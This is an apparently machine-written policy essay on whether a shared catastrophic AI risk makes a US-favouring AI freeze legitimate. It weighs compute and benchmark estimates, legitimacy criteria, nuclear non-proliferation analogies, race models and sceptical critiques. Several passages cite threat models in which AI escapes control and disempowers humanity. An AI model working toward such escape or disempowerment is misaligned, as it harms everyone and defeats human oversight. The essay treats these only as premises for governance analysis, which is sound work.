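# Whether a shared catastrophic risk can make an AI freeze that preserves the leader's advantage legitimate

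## What a lead-preserving AI freeze is and what would make it legitimate

An AI freeze is an agreement to halt or limit either advances in AI capability or the resources developers use to make those advances. The main resource is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. A freeze is lead-preserving if it maintains the gap between the leading states and those behind them, whether or not anyone intends it to. In most of the debate, the United States is the leading state, and China and all other states are behind it.

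Advocates of a freeze offer a safety rationale. They argue that without a freeze, loss of human control over AI or its catastrophic misuse would harm all parties, including the leader. Sceptics fear lock-in, in which a rule that stops others from catching up fixes today's ranking for the long term. The dispute became practical in 2026, when employees and heads of American AI companies called for pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping them.

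### Three rules that share a name

People use the word "freeze" for at least three different rules. A capability halt holds every state at the current level of its best models. A compute halt stops everyone from adding processing power but lets researchers keep looking for better methods. A common ceiling lets every state rise to the same agreed level of compute or capability, and no further.

A small example shows how far the rules differ. Suppose the leading state has 9 units of compute and the trailing state has 1, about the ratio between the United States and China that *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates. Suppose also that both stocks would grow 2.5-fold a year without any rule. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024. The trailing state would then need about 2.4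 years to reach the leader's present 9 units, and by then the leader would have 81.

| Rule | Compute gap, starting at 9 to 1 | Gap between the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability halt | Open: both states may go on building | Stays where it is |
| Compute halt | Stays at 9 to 1 | Open: better methods may widen or narrow it |
| Common ceiling of 9 units of compute | Closes in about 2.4 years, if the trailing state can get the chips | Probably narrows |
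| Common ceiling on capability | Open: both states may go on building | Closes when the trailing state reaches the ceiling |

A higher common ceiling would preserve the leader's advantage for longer. With a ceiling of 90 units instead of 9, both states would keep growing at the same rate for two and a half years, with the ratio still 9 to 1, and the trailing state would catch up only after almost five years. It would also need chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. If American export controls stayed in force, the same ceiling for both states could work for years much like a compute halt on the trailing state alone.

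The effect of a rule also depends on which uses of compute it covers. Suppose that a common ceiling allows each state half a unit for research and doesn't restrict other uses. The two states' research budgets are now equal, but the leader has 8.5 units left for deploying AI and the trailing state has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack reaches the same figure for a United States that merely matched Chinese research spending. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest as one option that American companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside users and 25% to safety work that they publish. If a treaty applied those percentages to both states, the remaining 5% would be 0.45 units for the leader and 0.05 for the trailing state, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 1.

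Under a capability ceiling, the two states might have equally good models, but the leader could still run nine copies for every one its rival could run. That difference in numbers would carry over to AI workers in the economy and the armed forces, and Parrack treats it as a large part of the real American advantage.

### How large the lead is

The United States has a large lead over China in AI compute by every estimate. Parrack's estimate of 9 to 1, from October 2026, is at the upper end. Epoch AI's count from customs records, published the same month, shows that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) gave shares of 77% and 12%, a little over 6 to 1.

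Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some tallies, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leave out smuggled chips. Omitting a third of China's stock would turn a true ratio of 6 to 1 into an apparent 9 to 1.

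The two countries are much closer on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at around 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March. The two series almost certainly measure different things, since Bloomberg's figure was about 9% two months after Stanford's was 2.7%.

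Analysts also measure China's lag in months, by the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about eight months in May 2026. Epoch AI found that it averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. In May 2026, Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which come mostly from Chinese companies, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the lag at two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

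Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as American models two months old. On CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months old. Easy tests also understate the differences between the best models. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a widely used test of graduate-level science, against 96% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on an unpublished software test. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. Outsiders have some reason for caution because CAISI is an agency of the leading state, though it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

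Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows the same spread. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it ranked ahead of the leading American models for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on tests of cyberattack skills. The cyber result is more relevant to a freeze that aims to prevent catastrophe.

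A ninefold lead in compute can shrink to a lead of a few months in the models, partly because a developer can train a frontier model with a small part of a country's total compute. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute that way. Knowledge also spreads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers who gossip, change employers or rebuild an innovation from public information, and who try harder once a rival has shown that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

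These disagreements affect whether a freeze preserves a lead at all. If Chinese models are 3% behind, a capability halt preserves almost no US advantage in quality, but if they are eight months behind, and further behind in cyber operations, the same halt shuts China out of abilities that matter to its security. A compute halt preserves a large US lead under any of the estimates. It would also restrict China where it is weakest. TIME notes that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010 and that a shortage of chips is what holds back its AI development.

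These figures also all describe a race in progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that China derives from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The larger the derived part, the more an American slowdown would slow China too, as Lifland and colleagues also argue. Parrack goes further and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could copy or steal most of it overnight. If that is right, a freeze during which American laboratories secured their models would turn an easily copied or stolen lead into a durable one, and a trailing state might reasonably object to the security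 measures more than to the halt.

### What legitimacy adds to agreement

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a standard for judging such an arrangement in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They distinguish normative legitimacy from perceived legitimacy, which they call "sociological". An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, meaning good moral grounds to make rules and penalize those who break them. It has perceived legitimacy if people widely believe that it has that right. A freeze could have only one of these, for example if it were morally well founded but met with contempt in Beijing, or widely supported but unjust.

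Legitimacy in either sense differs from acceptance under pressure. A trailing state might sign because the leader threatened to cut off its chips or offered to pay, but it would then have a reason to comply only while the threat or the money lasted. Someone who regards a rule-maker as legitimate has what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, which holds even for a rule he thinks is mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane are therefore wary of treating a signature as proof of legitimacy. They give the example of the World Trade Organization, where a weak state suffers so badly by staying out that its membership is hardly voluntary.

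They propose several tests, which apply most naturally to a freeze that has a standing body to run and inspect it.

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights such as physical security and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must deliver goods that people could not otherwise obtain, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would deliver significantly more.
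- **Integrity.** Its conduct must not depart grossly from its stated procedures and goals.
- **Consent of democracies.** There is a strong presumption against an institution that lacks the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights.
- **Openness to challenge.** It must justify its policies in public, give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and allow them to contest its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

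Comparative benefit is a demanding test for a lead-preserving freeze. Such a freeze loses much of its claim to legitimacy if a common ceiling would avert the same catastrophe at no greater risk and let the trailing states rise to it. The freeze would also be less legitimate, on grounds of integrity, if the leader halted civilian laboratories in the name of safety but exempted its own military programmes.

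Buchanan and Keohane deny that an undemocratic government's consent can confer legitimacy, so on their view China's signature would not make a freeze legitimate, and its refusal would not by itself make one illegitimate. A freeze without China might still fail their standard, because it could not deliver the safety that justified it. Openness to challenge, another part of the standard, is meant to protect people whom the consent of democracies leaves out, including those who live under undemocratic governments.

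Buchanan and Keohane concede that a minimum standard of human rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate global governance institutions and take more than a fair share of the benefits. The complaint against a lead-preserving freeze is nearly the same. Because people disagree about what fairness requires, the essay relies instead on institutions being open to challenge. A freeze with fixed review dates and a way for trailing states to contest the baseline would therefore have a better claim to legitimacy than a permanent one.

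The first three tests are presumptions. An institution that fails one or two of them might still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, the outlook without it is grim enough, and it has the means and the will to correct the fault. Advocates of an unequal freeze can appeal to this emergency exception, but a grim outlook meets only one of its three conditions.

Whether the stated reason is credible is another separate question. A leader may cite a real danger while caring mostly about its lead, or cite it sincerely and not be believed. The second is a real possibility in China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on the American calls for a slowdown: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma is talking about motive, and he could be right even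 if the danger were real.

The leader's motive does bear on whether a freeze is justified when other states can't check the evidence for it. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds the information outsiders need to judge it to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer may reasonably infer that the car is bad. A trailing state that hears the safety rationale is in a similar position, because American companies hold much of the evidence about dangerous AI.

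The legitimacy of a lead-preserving freeze therefore depends on two questions. Would a danger that all states really share justify a rule that leaves them unequal? If so, could the trailing states know that the leader is proposing the freeze because of the danger and not to protect its lead?

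## The case that a shared catastrophe justifies an unequal freeze

Advocates of a freeze on advanced AI start from the danger and treat the ranking of states as secondary. Their argument has four premises.

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would strike every state, including the one whose laboratories caused it.
2. No state can avert it by stopping alone, because the others would carry on.
3. The freeze binds the leading state as well as the states behind it.
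4. The leader keeps its advantage as a side effect. The purpose of the freeze is to prevent the catastrophe.

Advocates conclude that if all four are true, a trailing state has the same reason to accept the freeze as the leader has to propose it. The inequality is a harm, but a smaller one than the catastrophe.

### A shared danger and an unequal result

The claim that everyone would suffer is easiest to defend for loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defends it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI researchers concede that humanity could probably survive AI-driven wars, cyberattacks, mass unemployment and police states. They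 don't think it could recover from AI systems that could permanently disempower it, and then it would hardly matter which country had built them.

Other dangers fall unevenly. If AI allowed one state to dominate another militarily, the first would gain what the second lost, and they would have no common interest in preventing it. The shared-risk argument therefore covers only the dangers that the leader would suffer too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, mixes the two kinds of danger. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard objects that when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems will remain under the control of the states that own them.

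Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was likely the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

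The argument assumes that the freeze binds the leader, and how much it does depends on the terms. Under a halt on new frontier models, the leader gives up its most advanced work and the revenue that work would have earned. It would give up much less if the halt exempted its military projects or began after it had finished its next model.

Advocates need this premise to distinguish a safety freeze from a rule that merely protects the leader. Suppose a treaty forbade only trailing states to train large models. The leader's laboratories would keep running the risks that supposedly justified the treaty, and the only certain result would be a wider gap. A government worried about loss of control would want both states to halt even if they were level, and would lose its reason for the halt if the danger disappeared. A government that wanted only to protect its lead would still want its rule without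 the danger, but would have nothing to protect if the states were level.

Real proposals can partly pass both tests. A government may fear a catastrophe and also like being ahead, which gives it a reason to prefer whichever rule reduces the danger while setting it back least.

### Nye's defence of nuclear inequality

The political scientist Joseph Nye made the best-known argument of this kind about nuclear weapons in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids every other party to acquire the weapons. Nye defended this arrangement on the grounds that nuclear war would become more likely if every state had an equal right to nuclear arms and exercised it, and that the states without weapons today would be among the victims. A state can therefore be safer with a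 lower status under the treaty than with an equal status in a world of many nuclear powers.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a hard case for this view, but Nye still held it afterwards. Ukraine had returned the Soviet warheads on its territory under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in exchange for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Nye (2022) argued that it was too simplistic to think keeping the warheads would have made Ukraine safe, and that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from their own arsenals. Even if he is right about countries in general, Ukraine shows that the value of accepting a lower status depends on what the stronger states do afterwards.

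Nye didn't defend nuclear inequality on any terms whatever. In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) he set out five maxims for states that rely on nuclear weapons:

- Self-defence is a just but limited cause.
- Nuclear weapons are never normal weapons.
- Their holders should minimise harm to innocent people.
- They should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- They should reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

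If these are conditions for tolerating the inequality, a privileged state that ignores them weakens its case for the privilege. The last maxim is the most relevant to lock-in because it implies that the privilege should shrink. To meet a comparable condition, an AI leader would have to show that its advantage would matter less over time, through a review date, a rising limit for others, or wider access to the systems it already had.

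In return, the treaty let states that gave up the weapons expect help with civilian nuclear power, a policy the United States had begun in the 1950s as Atoms for Peace. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye explains that Washington hoped the exports would persuade other countries to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and would give the United States leverage over the buyers. Such help can thus make a state's lower status more tolerable while also making the state more dependent.

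In a note to his 1981 article *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, Nye discloses that he had been responsible for much of the policy it discusses as a deputy undersecretary of state, and warns readers that this may have made him less objective. The classic defence of nuclear inequality therefore came from an official of a state that benefited from it, though this doesn't refute his argument.

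An AI freeze would be easier to justify than the NPT in one respect, because it would stop the leader from advancing, whereas the NPT put no ceiling on the nuclear powers' arsenals. But a state uses nuclear weapons mainly to deter attack, and it uses AI every day in its economy, its science and its armed forces. Being behind could therefore be a greater disadvantage in AI than in nuclear weapons, even if nobody fights a war.

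### Three proposals for AI

The 2026 debate took shape around "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

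The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By this they mean AI research carried out by AI systems, which could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, because they wrote that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to do so unilaterally and that the world lacks the tools to do it together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a leading advocate of fast development, had said after a security incident involving his company's own models that pacing might be necessary to give society time to adapt.

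Several signatories gave the shared-risk argument as their reason. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared an international race that every nation would lose.

The letter doesn't mention the ranking of states. Read literally, a limit on the frontier would slow those at it and leave the states behind free to catch up, so it would work more like a common ceiling than a compute halt. But the signatories left the design open, and they addressed their request to the government of the leading state. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them.

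Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a fuller plan in September. It has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

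Amodei denies that pacing means halting. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed coordinating with China while continuing export controls.

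The plan's effect on the American lead depends on whether China joins. Until it does, American companies would slow down while Chinese companies did not, which would use up the lead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that this slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If China joined and both sides slowed down equally, the plan would preserve the lead.

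If the lead over China is about eight months, as CAISI estimated, a slowdown that preserves it can last at most eight months, well short of a year or two. It might last somewhat longer if Chinese progress also slowed. Otherwise, his plan depends on Chinese participation or a larger lead.

Amodei also says that the right plan would protect the lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An American executive who wants his government's support has good reason to offer this reassurance, so it doesn't prove that he proposed pacing to preserve the lead. But a trailing state will find it harder to regard preserving the lead as a mere side effect when an advocate presents it as a benefit.

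The MIRI researchers propose a halt that could last for decades. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit, which would be the same in every country, is below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that amount, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. States would also locate their AI chips, concentrate them in monitored facilities, and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods could make small training runs dangerous.

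Scher and colleagues themselves say the halt would forgo useful AI, open some paths to authoritarian abuse, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, hurt industry and financial markets, and cede the American lead. But it would create a different inequality, because the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and other states would join only if the council expanded. The MIRI researchers defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who has power and keeps decisions fast. A country such as India or Brazil would face the same ceiling on AI as the United States and China but have less say in the rules.

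### When a trailing state should accept

A simple calculation shows how likely catastrophe must be for a trailing state to gain by accepting an unequal freeze. Let R be the value to that state of a race that ends without catastrophe, F the value of a freeze that leaves it in second place, and C the value of a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, and assume the freeze removes this risk completely.

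Racing is then worth (1 − p)R + pC on average, and the freeze is worth F. The freeze is better if

p > (R − F) / (R − C).

The numerator is what the state gives up by staying out of a race that would have gone well, and the denominator is what it would lose if the race went badly. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | R | F | C | Risk above which the state should accept |
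|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable second place | 58 | 50 | 0 | 14% |
| Harsh second place | 58 | 30 | 0 | 48% |
| Tolerable second place, much worse catastrophe | 58 | 50 | −200 | 3% |

The value of 58 could be the average of a one-in-five chance that the trailing state overtakes the leader, worth 90, and a four-in-five chance that it remains second, worth 50. A freeze worth 50 takes away only the chance to overtake, and a 14% risk of catastrophe is enough to justify it. A freeze worth 30 leaves the state worse off than ordinary second place, perhaps because it can no longer respond to what the leader does with its advantage, and the risk needed to justify it rises to nearly 50%.

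Advocates who think that AI could cause human extinction will say that C should be far below zero. If C is −200, a risk of 3% is enough. Scher and colleagues make the same argument without numbers when they point out that governments impose strict safeguards against far smaller risks, such as nuclear accidents.

Published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of these thresholds. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a range of 10% to 25% from Amodei. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, says experts are divided between a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and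 a chance above 90%. The lower range includes the 14% threshold but falls well short of 48%. A risk above 90% would justify all three freezes in the table.

These figures estimate the total risk from AI, and a freeze would remove only some of it, so none of them is quite the p in the formula. If a 5% risk remained after the freeze, through cheating or a dangerous discovery on a small computer, the threshold in the first case would rise from 14% to about 18%. The effect of a signature would also vary by state. China's refusal could restart the race, but the refusal of a state with no frontier laboratory might add only a fraction of a percentage point to the risk. That state would have little self-interested reason to accept the burdens of a freeze that the others would keep up without it.

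The leader also has a threshold, which may differ from the trailing state's. Suppose it values a race that goes well at 80, a freeze in first place at 75 and a catastrophe at 0. It should then want the freeze if the risk exceeds about 6%. If both governments sincerely put the risk at 10%, the leader would be right to propose the freeze and the trailing state right to refuse it. Refusal is therefore weak evidence that a trailing state doesn't take the danger seriously, and a leader's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the danger is a pretext.

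F may well be the decisive number. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In terms of the formula, permanence lowers F so far that no believable risk reaches the threshold. If a government considered permanent second place as bad as the catastrophe, the threshold would be 100%.

Yet for a state that expects to lose, a race can be worse than a freeze even without any risk of catastrophe. Suppose victory would give the winner military dominance, so that losing the race would be worth only 10 to the trailing state instead of 50. With one chance in five of winning, racing would be worth 26 on average, so a freeze worth 50 would be better at any level of risk. A likely loser gains more from stopping everyone when an advantage from AI would be more decisive, provided the freeze actually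 stops the leader.

### What the race models add

The calculation treats the risk of racing as fixed. Game theorists have asked where that risk comes from and how it changes with the gap between competitors.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is subtracted from its ability, and the team with the highest result wins. The chance of disaster falls from 1 to 0 as the winner's level of safety rises from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

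In a race between two teams that know each other's ability, the leader is ahead by a margin d. If the leader chooses a safety level s, its rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. The rival's payoff is then about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The rival gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake. With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the margin to 0.4 cuts the chance to 20%.

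This result formally supports Amodei's idea that the lead limits how far a leader can slow down. It also gives advocates a safety reason to value the lead, because a narrow gap in an open race pushes both sides to take risks. But this reason applies only while the race continues. Once a verified freeze binds both sides, the leader no longer needs a margin to be careful and would need another justification for keeping one.

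*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies the trade-off between speed and safety to rival states rather than development teams. A state that loses a race for a security technology has to live beside the winner, whereas a team that loses a commercial race may go out of business. This raises enmity, in the earlier model's sense, and makes gambling on safety more tempting for a state with no other way to catch up.

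*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence from the assumptions used to justify it. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three consequences. A rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack before the project was complete. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And whoever controlled it at home could escape democratic checks.

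Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint to racing, and races only if it expects the other to. Axios calls the competition between the laboratories a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties that make cheating unprofitable, but in a trust dilemma they mainly need assurance that the other side is holding back, which Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide.

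With the illustrative numbers, both descriptions can be right, at different levels of danger. Suppose the leader stops and the trailing state secretly continues, certain to win a prize worth 90 unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability p. Cheating is then worth 90(1 − p) and the freeze is worth 50, so the trailing state gains by cheating if the risk is below about 44%. Below 14%, it would rather race than join the freeze. Between 14% and 44%, it wants a joint freeze but would cheat if it could do so undetected, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 44%, it would keep to the freeze if it were sure the leader would too. So if the leader cites a risk of 10% or 20%, that may be enough to make a freeze attractive to the trailing state, but not enough to make inspections and penalties unnecessary.

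The models also treat information differently. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, because close rivals then cut safety to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman want states to know more about each other's compliance. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns a race and the second a freeze. But inspectors who check compliance will also learn something about ability, so if the freeze collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous than the one before it.

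Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspection depends on the assumption that superintelligence would be a distinct project, easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That assumption was more natural in 2024. Amodei now describes AI systems across the commercial industry that help build their successors, and inspectors can't as easily separate that work from ordinary product development.

### Why prudent acceptance does not make the terms fair

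Even if the danger is real, the risk is above the threshold and a trailing state would be wise to sign, it doesn't follow that the freeze is justified to that state. The reason is clear from the formula.

If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, it is worth about 46 to the trailing state in the first case, so the state should accept any freeze worth more than that. Racing is worth 29 at a risk of 50%, and less than 12 at 80%. A prudent state will therefore accept worse terms as the danger grows. If prudent acceptance made terms fair, almost any terms would become fair once the danger was large enough. The captain of the only lifeboat could charge drowning passengers everything they owned, and they would agree in order to survive, whether or not the price was fair.

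Pressure has the same effect. Salib would have the United States prepare to restrict trade with China to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat makes racing less valuable without making the freeze any better. A state should accept the harsh freeze, worth 30, only if the risk is above 48%. If threats reduced the value of racing from 58 to 35, that threshold would fall to about 14%, roughly what it was for the tolerable freeze without threats. An observer who saw the state sign couldn't tell whether it had been offered the tolerable freeze or threatened into the harsh one. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions where those were not enough.

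Advocates of an unequal freeze argue that the risk grows while states bargain over terms. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it becomes that chips will spread and that methods will improve beyond the reach of any monitoring. If a dispute over fairness delayed the freeze until it no longer worked, the trailing states would suffer along with everyone else. Advocates can add that a freeze burdens the leader too, because the leader gives up advances it was best placed to make.

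That reply supports signing something soon, but not terms that favour the leader, who could also save time by offering the trailing state better ones. If both sides face a disaster, the leader has as much to lose from delay as the trailing state, and its refusal to improve the offer is as dangerous as the trailing state's refusal to accept it.

The formula also compares the freeze only with an unrestrained race, while Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit requires comparing it with other feasible agreements too. If a common ceiling would remove as much risk as a compute halt but be worth 55 to the trailing state instead of 50, the danger would justify choosing either agreement over racing, but it would give the trailing state no reason to accept the halt instead of the ceiling.

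## The case that leaders always call restraint on others common security

Sceptics argue that powerful states have long described the international order that suits them as the one that keeps everybody safe. If so, the safety rationale for an AI freeze is the latest example, and trailing states should treat it as they would any claim by an interested party. The same danger may justify several kinds of freeze, and sceptics expect the leading state to favour the kind that keeps it ahead.

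### Carr and the harmony of interests

E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, made the classic version of this argument in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He attacked the doctrine of the harmony of interests, which holds that what is good for each member of a community is also good for the whole. Economists had popularised it to defend free markets. Carr replied that the doctrine worked only if one left out the weak, "who must be driven to the wall" (quoted in Domsalla, *The Twenty Years’ Crisis Precis*).

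Statesmen between the world wars applied the same doctrine to nations. They reasoned that every nation has an interest in peace, so a nation that disturbs the peace must be irrational or wicked. Carr answered that this common interest hides a disagreement between states that want to keep the existing order without fighting and states that want to change it without fighting. A peace that preserves the existing order gives the first group everything it wants. The argument also applies to AI. All states want to avoid a catastrophe, but the leader would like to do so while keeping its lead, and the trailing states would like to do so on more equal terms.

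Carr thought that privileged groups, including the satisfied powers, invoked the harmony of interests "in perfect sincerity" and presented their own interest as everyone's without noticing. A trailing state therefore can't judge whether a freeze serves everyone by finding out whether the leader believes its own warning. An American official could honestly fear losing control of AI and still come to believe, without conscious calculation, that the safest policy is the one that keeps the United States in front.

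Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, lists collective security, disarmament and free trade among the principles that Carr regarded as slogans of the privileged. But he adds that Carr did not think such appeals were always invalid. Carr advised looking for the interests behind them, a weaker and more defensible position than dismissing them all.

Carr's own judgement also shows how this kind of suspicion can go wrong. His main policy recommendation was appeasement, and Wilson notes that the benefit of the doubt he gave Hitler soon looked rash. Although Carr saw through the rhetoric of the satisfied powers, he trusted a dissatisfied one too much. Someone in the AI debate who examines only the leader's motives could make the same mistake about a state that wants to overtake the leader.

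### How naming a threat changes the rules

Securitization theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues developed in Copenhagen in the 1990s, describes what happens when a speaker with authority declares that something valuable faces an existential threat. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains permission for measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or limits on rights. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, where opponents could have bargained over it.

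The theory is about who can declare a threat, whose agreement they need and what exceptional measures they obtain. It takes no position on whether the threat is real. In an AI freeze, the speakers are mostly companies and officials in the leading state, who say that humanity is threatened. The exceptional measure is a rule that stops sovereign states from developing a technology that their rivals already have. But the speakers need agreement from a foreign audience as well as a domestic one. A warning that persuades Congress to restrict chip exports doesn't give anyone in Beijing or Delhi a reason to accept the restriction.

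Exceptional measures can also outlast the emergency. Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka apply Carr's argument to nuclear weapons in *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013). They argue that the effort to stop them spreading has created a permanent justification for intervention and war. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invading governments cited weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no active nuclear programme.

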